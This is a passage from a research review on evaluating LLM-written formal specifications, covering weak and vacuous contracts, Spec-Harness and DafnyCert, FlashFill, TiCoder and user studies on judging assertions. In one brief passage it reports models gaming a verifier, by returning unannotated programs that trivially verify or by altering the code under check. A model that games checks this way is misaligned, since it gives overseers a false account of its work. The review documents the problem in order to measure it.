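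The 535 successes are 7.79% of all attempts on this set. Vempaty and colleagues compare this with a published figure of 1.88% for the same model without VCG, but caution that the two results were obtained with different budgets and opportunities for repair. They are also evaluating their own system, and all their main results come from one model.

### A contract that is both too weak and too strong

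A contract can be wrong in two opposite ways and still verify. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give the example of a Java method called `changeCase`. It turns a lowercase letter into the same letter in upper case, does the reverse for an uppercase letter, and returns every other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
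ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

`requires` introduces the precondition, and `\result` stands for the output. The postcondition is too weak because it accepts any uppercase letter for the input "b", so it allows "Q" as well as "B", and it accepts any character for the input "B". The precondition is too strong because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The verifier reports no errors because the method satisfies the postcondition on every input the precondition permits.

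An older score is the fraction of the method's mutants that fail to verify against the contract. With 33 mutants, this contract scores 0.36, an empty one scores 0.09, and an exact one scores 0.94. The score ranks the three contracts correctly but does not show what to repair. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two defects but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

Spec-Harness, the tool of Misu and colleagues, gives four scores instead of one:

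- Postcondition correctness is the share of right outputs that the contract accepts.
- Postcondition completeness is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. An output counts as rejected only if the precondition permits the input.
- Precondition correctness is the share of valid inputs that the precondition permits.
- Precondition completeness is the share of invalid inputs, on which the method fails, that the precondition excludes.

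The first two extend Lahiri's technique of testing a specification on known and changed outputs. To compute the scores, the tool replaces the body of the method with a fixed input and output. The verifier then tries to prove that the contract accepts this pair and, separately, that the contract rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the pair out, so a weak verifier doesn't lower the score.

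Suppose the tests for `changeCase` consist of four characters, each with two wrong outputs:

| Input | Right output | Does the precondition permit the input? | Is the right output accepted? | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | B | Yes | Yes | "b" but not "C" |
| B | b | Yes | Yes | Neither "B" nor "c" |
| + | + | No | Yes | Neither "A" nor "-" |
| ~ | ~ | No | Yes | Neither "A" nor "+" |

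Postcondition correctness is 4 out of 4. The contract doesn't cover "+" and "~", so it can't be wrong about them. Postcondition completeness is 1 out of 8, so the postcondition needs to be stronger. Precondition correctness is 2 out of 4, so the precondition needs to be weaker. Precondition completeness doesn't apply because no character makes the method fail.

Repairing only the precondition raises the precondition's score to 4 out of 4 but leaves completeness at 1 out of 8. Using an exact postcondition with the old precondition would raise completeness to only 4 out of 8, because the contract would still not cover "+" and "~". Making both repairs gives full marks.

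### How common weak contracts are

Misu and colleagues applied these scores to 14,934 contracts that a Java verifier had accepted. Six language models and two older tools had written the contracts for methods from two benchmarks. Only 35.6% of the contracts both accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Almost 23% of the accepted contracts had no postcondition, and in more than half of these cases the output contained no specification at all. One combination of prompt and model appeared to verify 38.5% of a benchmark, but each of its 255 successes was the original program without annotations. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program.

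Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate, 94% on the first benchmark, but only 2% of its contracts reached the threshold on both postcondition scores. Houdini generates many conditions from templates and removes those that the verifier refutes. A verifier assumes that preconditions are true, so it never refutes them. Contradictory preconditions such as x > 0 and x < 0 therefore accumulate and make the contract vacuous. In about nine out of ten of Houdini's accepted contracts with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

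These percentages are approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the contracts, and their judgement of whether a contract was adequate matched the tool's in 67 cases. Most disagreements involved preconditions that exclude valid inputs.

#### Tests and references compared

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in Rust. They examined 7,081 accepted programs from four systems and five models. They looked for vacuous contracts, tested each contract on right and wrong outputs and on invalid inputs, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the programs passed all three checks.

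The search for vacuous contracts flagged only about 1.5% of the programs. Vacuity is easy to define and can often be proved automatically, but most inadequate contracts are not vacuous. For example, the generated contract for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

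Tests rejected another 23.6% of all accepted programs. Of those that passed every test, Wang and colleagues could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The rest may still be equivalent, because the proofs may have failed only because of the prover's limits. More than half of all the flagged programs were flagged only because such a proof failed.

To find out what the tests miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to contracts they had already proved equivalent to their references. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes. One change they missed deleted the precondition N > 0, which should have made the contract accept inputs with N = 0. But every invalid input in the tests also broke a second condition, that the array have length N, so the changed contract still rejected them all. Wang and colleagues recommend that each invalid input break a different condition.

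The acceptance rate was also a poor guide to which model wrote better contracts. DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama's, but its contracts were not clearly closer to the references on the tasks that Wang and colleagues could score for both models.

Sometimes the reference was too weak. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references out of 762 and found probable defects in 36 of them. One of these, for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted contracts from the models did require this, so the comparison counted them as different from the reference. After the researchers added the condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 matched.

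### Two programs as evidence of weakness

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) can show, without a reference, that a contract does not fully determine a program's output. It looks for a second program that verifies against the same contract but gives a different output for some permitted input. The two programs and the input are the evidence, which anyone can check by running Dafny.

Another case is a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its inputs are the heights of the existing rungs and the largest distance a person can climb in one step. Its postcondition is `result >= 0`, as in the maximum example. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, which also verifies. With a single rung at height 463 and a step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the new one returns 0. The contract was labelled "strong" in the benchmark it came from.

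The definitions refer only to the contract. If A(x) is the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts for input x, then

```
strong:  A(x) contains exactly one output for every permitted x
weak:    A(x) contains more than one output for some permitted x
```

A strong contract must also permit at least one input. "Weak" in this sense differs from "too weak", which depends on what the user wanted.

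DafnyCert tries to prove that a contract is strong by using Dafny to show that two calls to the method with the same input return equal results. Dafny verifies a call using only the method's contract, not its code. Suppose the contract for the maximum requires the result to be in the list and no element to be larger. If r and s are two results for the same list, then r ≥ s because s is in the list, and s ≥ r because r is in the list. So r and s are equal, and the contract is strong. The contract `result >= 0` does not imply that two results are equal.

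If this proof fails, the contract may still be strong, so DafnyCert next searches for evidence of weakness. It mutates the program, keeps the mutants that verify, and runs them on up to about 200 permitted inputs. Random inputs would often violate a precondition such as "the rungs are in ascending order", so the tool uses the precondition to construct inputs that satisfy it.

Silva and colleagues tried this on 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. DafnyCert settled 91.3% of them automatically. The researchers completed four of the rest by hand, and a Claude agent completed the other 336. The same validator checked all the evidence, so the labels don't depend on trusting the agent. Of the contracts, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. We can infer little about specifications in general from this proportion, because a model had been asked to write weak contracts for one of the benchmarks.

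Replacing the program with one that returns a default value, such as 0, was enough to expose about 69% of a sample of 431 weak contracts.

The labels that other people and models had given the same contracts better indicate how hard it is to spot a weak contract. In the larger benchmark, 252 of the 359 single-method files that a model had produced as "strong" were weak (70.2%). In the smaller benchmark, human annotators had judged each contract, and 19 of the roughly 185 they labelled "strong" were weak. This is further evidence that experts can overlook a missing condition, as they did with the "common elements" specification.

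### Using the scores to write better contracts

Misu and colleagues also gave the Spec-Harness scores to three coding agents while the agents were writing contracts. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents, and the researchers had built the third, VeriAct, to work with the verifier and these scores. Each agent worked on 120 methods from each benchmark, once with only the verifier and once with the scores as well. The final evaluation used tests that the agents had never seen.

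| Agent and benchmark | Verified, without → with scores | Verified and adequate, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% |

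A contract again counts as "adequate" if it scores at least three quarters on both postcondition scores. More contracts were adequate in every row, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on the first. VeriAct, the agent designed for this purpose, gained less than Codex.

In five of the six rows, the verifier accepted fewer contracts. A stronger postcondition takes more work to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls for each method. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the target on the practice tests but didn't pass verification. Anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that the scores had made the agents worse.

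Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, use similar feedback to select data for training models to write assertions inside programs. Before training, the models tended to write assertions such as `len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of every list. The researchers kept an annotated program for training only if its assertions held when run on correct programs and rejected enough mutants. Training on these programs raised the rate at which the models' assertions rejected faulty programs, in the best case to more than four times its original value.

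### Why one output per input is not enough

A natural remedy is to accept only contracts that are strong in the sense of Silva and colleagues. Such a contract can't be satisfied by both 462 and 0. But whether a contract allows only one output and whether it fits the request are separate questions:

| Request and contract | One output for each permitted input? | Fits the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum: the result is zero or more | No | No |
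| Maximum: the result is in the list and no element is larger | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum: the result is 0 | Yes | No |
| Maximum: the list has one element, and the result is that element | Yes | No |
| A shortest list: the result is in the collection and no list in it is shorter | No | Yes |

The third contract is strong, and the program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Silva and colleagues confirmed one real case of this kind. Human annotators had labelled a contract "weak", but DafnyCert proved that it was strong. The researchers read the task description and found that the contract allowed only one behaviour, which was not the one described. DafnyCert can't detect such a mistake because it never uses the description. But ten other contracts that a benchmark had labelled "weak" and that turned out to be strong all matched their descriptions.

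The fourth contract is strong because its precondition removes every difficult input. A correct maximum program satisfies it, but a reader learns nothing from it about [5, 3, 7]. Precondition correctness would expose this, so a test for strength doesn't replace the Spec-Harness scores.

The last contract is weak, but it omits nothing that the request requires. If the collection contains [1], [2] and [3, 4], both [1] and [2] are shortest lists, and the request allows either. DafnyCert could correctly show that the contract is weak by finding two programs that satisfy it but return different lists. Silva and colleagues therefore treat weakness as proof of a defect only for tasks with a single intended behaviour. A contract that allowed only one of the two lists would be too strong, like one that fixes the order of the elements two lists share.

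Wang and colleagues face the same question when generated contracts are stronger than a reference. For the smallest number in an array, the extra condition belonged in the reference, but other extra conditions may restrict a task that someone deliberately left open. They recommend adding a condition only if the task requires it and the existing program still verifies.

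## Studies that clarify intent by asking users about examples

If the contract for a maximum function only requires a result of zero or more, the function can return 0 for any list, and the contract doesn't show whether the user would object. Most users can say what the function should return for a particular list, even though few can repair a formula. Several systems therefore ask users about single examples and use the answers to choose between programs.

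The approach grew out of programming by example. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied spreadsheet help forums and found that people mostly described what they wanted with input-output examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of messy text. The expert's first program copied the 12 characters after the first "]", and the second looked for the first hyphen. Each failed on a line the user had not mentioned. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and worked on all the user's data. Such exchanges could take days. Gulwani's synthesizer replaced the expert and needed less than 0.1 seconds per round on average. Microsoft later released it in Excel 2013 as FlashFill.

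### How FlashFill handles many fitting programs

Suppose a user types 706 next to the phone number 425-706-7709. Gulwani lists several programs that fit this example, including the three below. They also agree on any other number with the same layout, but an extension at the end separates them:

| Program | 425-706-7709 | 510-220-5586 | 425-706-7709-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second number | 706 | 220 | 706 |
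| Take the text between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 220 | 706-7709 |
| Take the second-to-last group of letters or digits | 706 | 220 | 7709 |

The last input is a distinguishing input because the programs return different outputs for it. A user who states the expected output rules out at least two of the programs.

FlashFill keeps every program it can express that fits the user's examples. It can store them all because they share parts. To extract 706, a program needs one rule for where the text starts and another for where it ends, and any suitable start rule works with any suitable end rule. With 20 rules of each kind, FlashFill stores 40 rules that together represent 400 programs.

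When the output has several pieces, FlashFill builds a graph with a node at each position between characters and at both ends of the output. An edge runs from each node to every later one and stores all the known ways to produce the text between them. Every path from the first node to the last is a way to build the whole output. For an output of 12 characters, the graph represents all 2,048 ways to cut it into pieces with only 78 edges. FlashFill builds a second graph from a second example and computes the programs that the two graphs have in common.

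It then ranks these programs by simplicity. Programs rank higher if they have fewer pieces, find text by patterns such as "the second number" instead of fixed character positions, or copy text from the input instead of storing it in the program. A program that prints 706 in every row also fits the first example, but it ranks low because 706 is stored in the program.

Finally, FlashFill runs the whole set of programs on every row of the spreadsheet. If the programs produce different outputs for a row, it fills in the top-ranked program's output and highlights the cell for the user to check. In Gulwani's tests on more than 100 tasks, no task needed more than four rounds of examples, and one round was typically enough if the user started with an example of each input format.

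Earlier researchers had proposed constructing a new input to distinguish any two programs that behave differently. Gulwani considered this unnecessary for spreadsheets because the programs only need to agree on the inputs in the sheet. One of his own cases shows the risk. A colleague wanted to count visits only to pages in a "pictures" folder, and FlashFill learned a program that included any address with at least six slashes. This was right for every address in the sheet, but it would wrongly include a later address such as `/um/people/sumitg/pubs/talks/index.html`.

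### Showing programs or asking questions

The author of several Excel textbooks warned that FlashFill could produce bad data, because users might miss an exception unless they examined the results very carefully. Users of a related Microsoft tool complained that they couldn't see what it was doing, so Microsoft let them display the top-ranked program. One expert user responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

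Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tried two ways to help users find such exceptions. The first describes the program in English and lets the user replace parts of it with alternatives from a list. The second runs the top-ranked program and its alternatives on the user's file and compares their outputs. At the first difference, it asks the user which of two pieces of text, if either, the program should extract. The system then adds the answer as a new example and searches again.

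Mayer and colleagues use a bibliography's author list as their example. The correct program takes everything between the first space and the first full stop after a word in "CamelCase", a category that here includes ordinary names such as "Wang". They admit that even a programmer would struggle to come up with this rule. The system can instead ask whether the output should contain "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", which a user can answer without knowing the rule.

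In the study, 29 people extracted data from three files: a list of banks, Amazon search results and a log from a bioinformatics laboratory. Mayer and colleagues compared a basic interface, where participants could only highlight examples, with versions that offered the new aids. They counted errors at 31 places they had chosen in advance as needing attention. Both aids significantly reduced errors without changing completion time. Participants trusted their results slightly more with the questions than with the program descriptions, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs. They suggest that questions draw users' attention to problems, whereas descriptions help only users who have already noticed one.

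Only one of the 29 participants had no programming experience, so the study doesn't show how well the aids work for most spreadsheet users. There were few questions, though, with no more than five rounds for any one kind of data.

Questions can also reduce the total number of examples a system needs. In a doctoral thesis, Mayer studied programs that print tree-shaped data as text. Choosing the questions well reduced their number from cubic to linear in the size of the problem, so doubling the size roughly doubles the number of questions instead of multiplying it by eight.

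### Generating examples the user did not think of

Questions drawn from the user's file can't cover cases the file doesn't contain. *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a system for regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some texts and reject others. Such patterns are hard to learn from examples alone, and the researchers could solve only 18 of 122 tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow that way.

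In one scenario, a user wants to accept phone numbers that consist of digits with an optional plus sign in front. The first five patterns the system proposes are all wrong. Three accept only the digits 7, 8 and 9, which happened to be in the user's examples, and two only require at least five characters. The user adds 123 as a counterexample, but the next five patterns are also wrong.

The system lets the user mark part of an example, such as the plus sign, as literal and another part as standing for any digit. It also generates new texts, some similar to the user's examples and some unusual, and groups them by whether the proposed pattern accepts them. The user can then label any text that is in the wrong group. If the user selects several patterns, the system generates texts that some of the patterns accept and others reject.

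Twelve programmers with varying knowledge of regular expressions used this system and a comparison system, in which they had to invent their own counterexamples and mark which parts of a proposed pattern they wanted to keep. All twelve finished their task with the new system, but only four did with the other. They also took less time with the new system, felt more confident and reported less mental demand. Even with so few people, a difference of eight is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the new system added both the markings and the generated texts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the generated texts alone contributed.

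*Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the search for a program, which synthesizers normally hide from the user, rather than on the examples.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

These systems search small languages made for one kind of task, where a program can often calculate where two candidates differ. This is much harder in a general language such as Python. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, lets a language model propose the inputs instead. It works as follows:

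1. The model writes many candidate programs and many tests for the same request.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks whether the test is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program shouldn't have to handle this input.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. An "undefined" discards nothing.
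6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a limit on the number of questions or runs out of tests.

The user receives the approved tests and a list of the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass. In a second version of TiCoder, the user can also type the correct output, and TiCoder then discards every program that returns something else.

The score for choosing a test is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger:

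```
score(test) = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)
```

A test that splits ten programs 5–5 scores 5/5 = 1, and one that splits them 8–2 scores 2/8 = 0.25. The even split leaves five programs whatever the user answers, while the uneven one leaves either eight or two, an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 if each program is equally likely to be the right one. A test that every program passes scores 0, because a yes would not rule out any programs.

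The five "remove duplicates" candidates from the Speculyzer section illustrate the rule. Candidate A keeps the first copy of each number, B removes every number that appears more than once, C keeps one copy of each number and sorts the result, D changes nothing, and E removes only adjacent repeats.

| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4] | A, C | B, D, E | 2/3 |
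| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | B | A, C, D, E | 1/4 |
| [2, 1] gives [2, 1] | A, B, D, E | C | 1/4 |

TiCoder asks about the first test. A user who wants B says no, which leaves B, D and E. TiCoder then asks about the second test, the only one that still separates these candidates. The user says yes, which leaves only B. If Speculyzer had already chosen B, it would have shown the second test immediately, because only B passes it. The test that best explains one program is therefore often a poor first question when the right program is still unknown.

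A user's answer can also correct a misleading ranking. Fakhoury and colleagues give an example with three programs and three tests, two of which have wrong expected outputs. The only correct program passes one test, while the others pass two and three, so ranking by tests passed would put the correct program last. If the user rejects one of the wrong tests, that answer eliminates both incorrect programs.

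### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short Python tasks: recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore, find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and find the largest product of an increasing run of numbers. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four with mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. The participants had to find the correct program, if they thought there was one.

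Each participant used a different assistant for each task. The first simply showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests were right and discarded programs accordingly, and the third hid the outputs of the same tests and asked the participant to supply them. The averages were:

| | Programs only | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation of the programs | 40% | 84% | 64% |
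| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The increase from 40% to 84%, which Lahiri also cites in his 2026 article, was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the increase to 64% was not. Participants reported significantly lower cognitive load on a standard questionnaire with both versions of TiCoder. The differences in time could be due to chance, but answering the questions evidently didn't slow people down much.

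When participants judged tests with TiCoder, they were right roughly twice as often as when they had the programs alone, but they were not significantly more confident. With the programs alone, they were wrong more often than right, yet they rated their success at 13.5 out of 20 on average.

The tests seem to have helped people think about the task as well as eliminate programs. Participants who saw only the programs had trouble asking what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example, while those who had tests could point to one of those.

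However, this setup favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each caught one or two of the wrong programs, and one of the five programs was always correct. Participants who answered correctly then had only three or four programs to compare. This raises the chance of guessing the right program from 20% to between 25% and 33%, which explains a small part of the improvement. Each percentage is based on only about 15 answers. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but Fakhoury and colleagues list nine of the 15 as working or studying in academia.

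### Simulated users

To test TiCoder on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues let the reference solution answer the questions. They used 427 problems from MBPP and the 164 from HumanEval, after removing examples from the HumanEval requests. For each problem, a model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. These are some of the results, as the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct:

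| Model and benchmark | No questions | One yes-or-no question | Five yes-or-no questions | Five questions, with outputs | A correct program among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2.5-7B, MBPP | 28.3 | 50.3 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo, HumanEval | 62.6 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

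The first question helps most, and weaker models gain more than stronger ones. For GPT-4-32k on MBPP, a single answered question worked slightly better than the 80.9% achieved by putting all of the benchmark's validation tests in the prompt.

In their abstract, Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of 45.97 percentage points from five questions with outputs. Their results section gives 45.73, but the detailed results for the seven models average about 33.5. The four older models gained about 44 points on average, while the three newer chat models gained between 16 and 22, which is the better guide for a user of a strong model.

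There is another reason to doubt the measurements. With CodeGen-6B on HumanEval, the top-ranked program was reportedly correct for 48.1% of problems after five questions, although the model had written a correct program for only 43.6%. Questions can only select from programs the model has written, so the two figures can't both describe the same set of programs.

Some of the gain also comes from ranking rather than from the users' answers. TiCoder ranks the remaining programs by the tests they pass, whereas the figures without questions are for a program picked at random. CodeT, which asks the user nothing, reached 65.8% on HumanEval, also with the examples removed. With code-davinci-002, TiCoder needed three yes-or-no questions to exceed this, reaching 70.3%. The comparison is rough because the success rates before ranking may have differed, but ranking alone could account for a good part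 of the improvement. Fakhoury and colleagues reply that CodeT gives users no more reason to trust a program, while TiCoder gives them tests they have approved. They also suggest combining the two methods.

The simulated user always knows the answer and never makes a mistake, so Fakhoury and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on what real users could achieve. Monty's simulated queries, described earlier, have the same limitation.

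### Readings that no candidate represents

A question can only distinguish between interpretations that the model has turned into programs. Like Speculyzer, TiCoder therefore has trouble with errors that all candidates share. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number when the user wants repeated numbers removed entirely, they all pass the test ending in [1, 2, 3, 4] and fail the one ending in [1, 3, 4]. Both tests score 0, so TiCoder ranks them last, even though either would reveal the misunderstanding.

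In the simulation with GPT-4-turbo on HumanEval, the top-ranked program was still wrong for about 16% of problems after five questions with outputs. For about 10% of all problems, none of the 100 programs was correct. More questions of the same kind could therefore have fixed at most about a third of these failures.

Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that when the candidates agree, TiCoder can still show the user some tests to describe what the candidates do. This could reveal an error they share, but it brings back the problem of choosing which tests to show. Lahiri defines the points worth asking about more broadly, as places where *different* models or coding agents would write programs that behave differently. Candidates from several models are less likely to share a misreading, although models trained on similar data may still share one.

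TiCoder can also waste a question because of how it scores tests. For a function that counts the share of zeros in a list, code-davinci-002 wrote 80 different programs and a test for the empty list. Eight programs passed the test, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score, so this test ranked first, with a score of 8/11 ≈ 0.73. But the reference solution also fails on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and TiCoder discarded no programs.

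### Wrong answers

A wrong answer is more harmful than a wasted question, because it discards every program that behaves correctly on that input. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of answering five questions without a mistake is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Asking more questions narrows the choice of programs but increases the risk of discarding the right one.

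In the study, participants' answers depended on whether TiCoder showed them an output. The smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0, is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this output accepted it, but half of the participants typed 3 when the output was hidden. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. Judging a proposed output may therefore be easier than supplying one partly because people tend to agree with the proposal, whether or not it is right. Participants didn't approve everything, though, and rejected a test that wrongly treated "Hello_world" as two lowercase words.

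Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. FlashFill has another safeguard, which is to compare the user's answers with each other. In one of Gulwani's examples, the user shortens names such as "Otis Daniels" to "Otis, D." but turns "Kimberly Jones" into "Kimberley, J.", with an extra e. No single program fits all the rows, and FlashFill finds no condition that explains the different one. It therefore sets that row aside, learns from the others and asks whether the user meant "Kimberly, J." This check requires some redundancy in the answers, but TiCoder chooses each question to be as different as possible from the information it already has.

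### What an approved example settles

Even a correct answer about a test can imply more than the user meant. Lahiri illustrates TiCoder with a request for the shared elements of two lists. The user approves a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], then rejects one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2], so TiCoder discards programs that keep repeated elements.

But the approved test also discards any program that returns [3, 2], although the request doesn't mention order. The user may have meant only that [2, 3] is one acceptable answer. In that case, the test is too strong as a specification. TiCoder keeps it with the code, where it could later reject a harmless change that returns the same elements in a different order. Letting users answer "this is fine, and so are others" would avoid the problem but eliminate fewer programs.

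But the example specifies the output for only one input. A program that removes every number occurring more than once passes the test in which [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4], but so does one that removes every 2. If no candidate removes every 2, nothing prompts TiCoder to ask about another list. This ambiguity is usually harmless for a spreadsheet with fixed rows, since the user can inspect the disputed ones. A function in a larger program will receive inputs that nobody has checked, so the approved examples need a relation or further tests to support them.

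### Questions for coding agents

Code that changes stored data requires longer questions than these. A test for a stack, a list where the last item added is the first one removed, has to create the stack, add an item and check that removing an item returns the same one. Users can still answer yes or no to such a test, but supplying the right result is harder because it may be a condition instead of a value. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore expect the yes-or-no version to extend better to such code, even though it produced smaller gains in the simulation.

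Coding agents now write and test whole features, often without anybody reading the code. For this use, Lahiri proposes asking users only where the request is likely to be ambiguous, and judging a system by how many correct specifications it obtains per question. He lists the design of such interactions, and their use in agents' everyday work, as open problems. As evidence for asking users, he cites the study with 15 programmers, who had a complete request and five short functions to compare. An agent that changes many files would first have to decide which of its choices to ask about, and running 100 alternative versions of a whole feature to find out would take far more computation than running 100 versions of a short function.

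## Studies of how well people understand specifications

TiCoder's users judged individual examples. A logical relation covers many more inputs, but it helps only readers who can understand it. The Speculyzer study collected only ratings of usefulness, but other researchers have tested understanding by giving people specifications with known errors.

### Judging assertions about Python functions

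The most direct test for generated code is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, which Zhanna Kaufman and three colleagues published in July 2026. They showed 86 Python programmers postconditions that older GPT models had written in the nl2postcond experiments. About two thirds of the programmers were professional developers. The postconditions covered 26 HumanEval functions, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each. The incorrect ones were too strong, so each would fail on at least one correct output.

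Each participant received ten functions. For each, they saw the request, the code and one of the two postconditions. They had to assume that the code was right and decide whether the postcondition described the function correctly. They also rated how completely the postcondition covered the function's behaviour and how confident they were.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not their answers were right. They could tell correct from incorrect postconditions to some degree, but they tended to accept too many, about 62% of the total when only half were correct.

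These rates determine how much a reader's approval is worth. Suppose readers make the same mistakes on other assertions:

| Share of assertions that are correct | Share correct among those a reader accepts | Share incorrect among those a reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 65% |
| 90% | 93% | 17% |

If nine out of ten of a model's assertions are correct, an assertion that a reader has approved is only slightly more likely to be correct than one nobody has read, and most of the reader's objections would be to correct assertions.

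Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference in accuracy. People may tend to accept what a machine proposes, and finding an error in a logical statement may take more effort than confirming a correct one. The response times fit the second explanation. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

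The averages hide large differences between functions. The table lists the five functions that the researchers later chose to study more closely. Each percentage comes from only about 10 to 20 answers.

| Function | Correct postcondition recognised | Incorrect postcondition recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Return the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats | 92% | 10% |
| Decide whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 77% | 18% |
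| Decide whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that all brackets match | 18% | 82% |
| Decide whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the other two | 82% | 75% |
| Return the largest even number in a range, or −1 if there is none | 61% | 60% |

The brackets function shows that people don't always lean towards acceptance, since most participants rejected its correct postcondition. In the first row, nearly everyone accepted an incorrect one. With `a` and `b` for the two lists, it was:

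```
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The last condition counts copies in the result, not in `a`, so it doesn't remove repeats, although it looks as if it does. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The expression on the right-hand side collects both copies of 1 from `a` and gives [1, 1], so the assertion fails on the correct result.

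### An assertion with two errors

Kaufman and colleagues use the function in the second row to show that one assertion can be too strong and too weak at once. For the request to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, a model might write:

```
assert not result or any(abs(x - y) < threshold
                         for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
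```

This means that either the result is False, or the list contains two unequal numbers whose distance is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives these verdicts:

| List | Right answer | Program's answer | Does the assertion accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1.0, 1.2] | True | True | Yes |
| [1.0, 5.0] | False | True | No |
| [1.0, 1.2] | True | False | Yes, wrongly |
| [2.0, 5.0, 2.0] | True | True | No, wrongly |

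The third row is an error of completeness. The assertion requires nothing when the result is False, so a program that always returns False satisfies it. The fourth row is an error of correctness. The condition `x != y` should stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values instead of positions, so it skips the two copies of 2.0, whose distance is zero.

Both errors disappear in this version, where `enumerate` supplies the position of each number:

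```
assert result == any(abs(x - y) < threshold
                     for i, x in enumerate(numbers)
                     for j, y in enumerate(numbers) if i != j)
```

As with the complete relation for "remove duplicates", the part after `==` is itself a program for the task.

A computer can find the correctness error without a human reader by running the assertion on a correct program with a list that contains repeats. This method misses the completeness error because the assertion never fails when a program returns False, so somebody has to think of a wrong answer that the assertion should reject. If a tool has already checked that an assertion is true of the program, the reader's main task is therefore to notice what the assertion leaves out.

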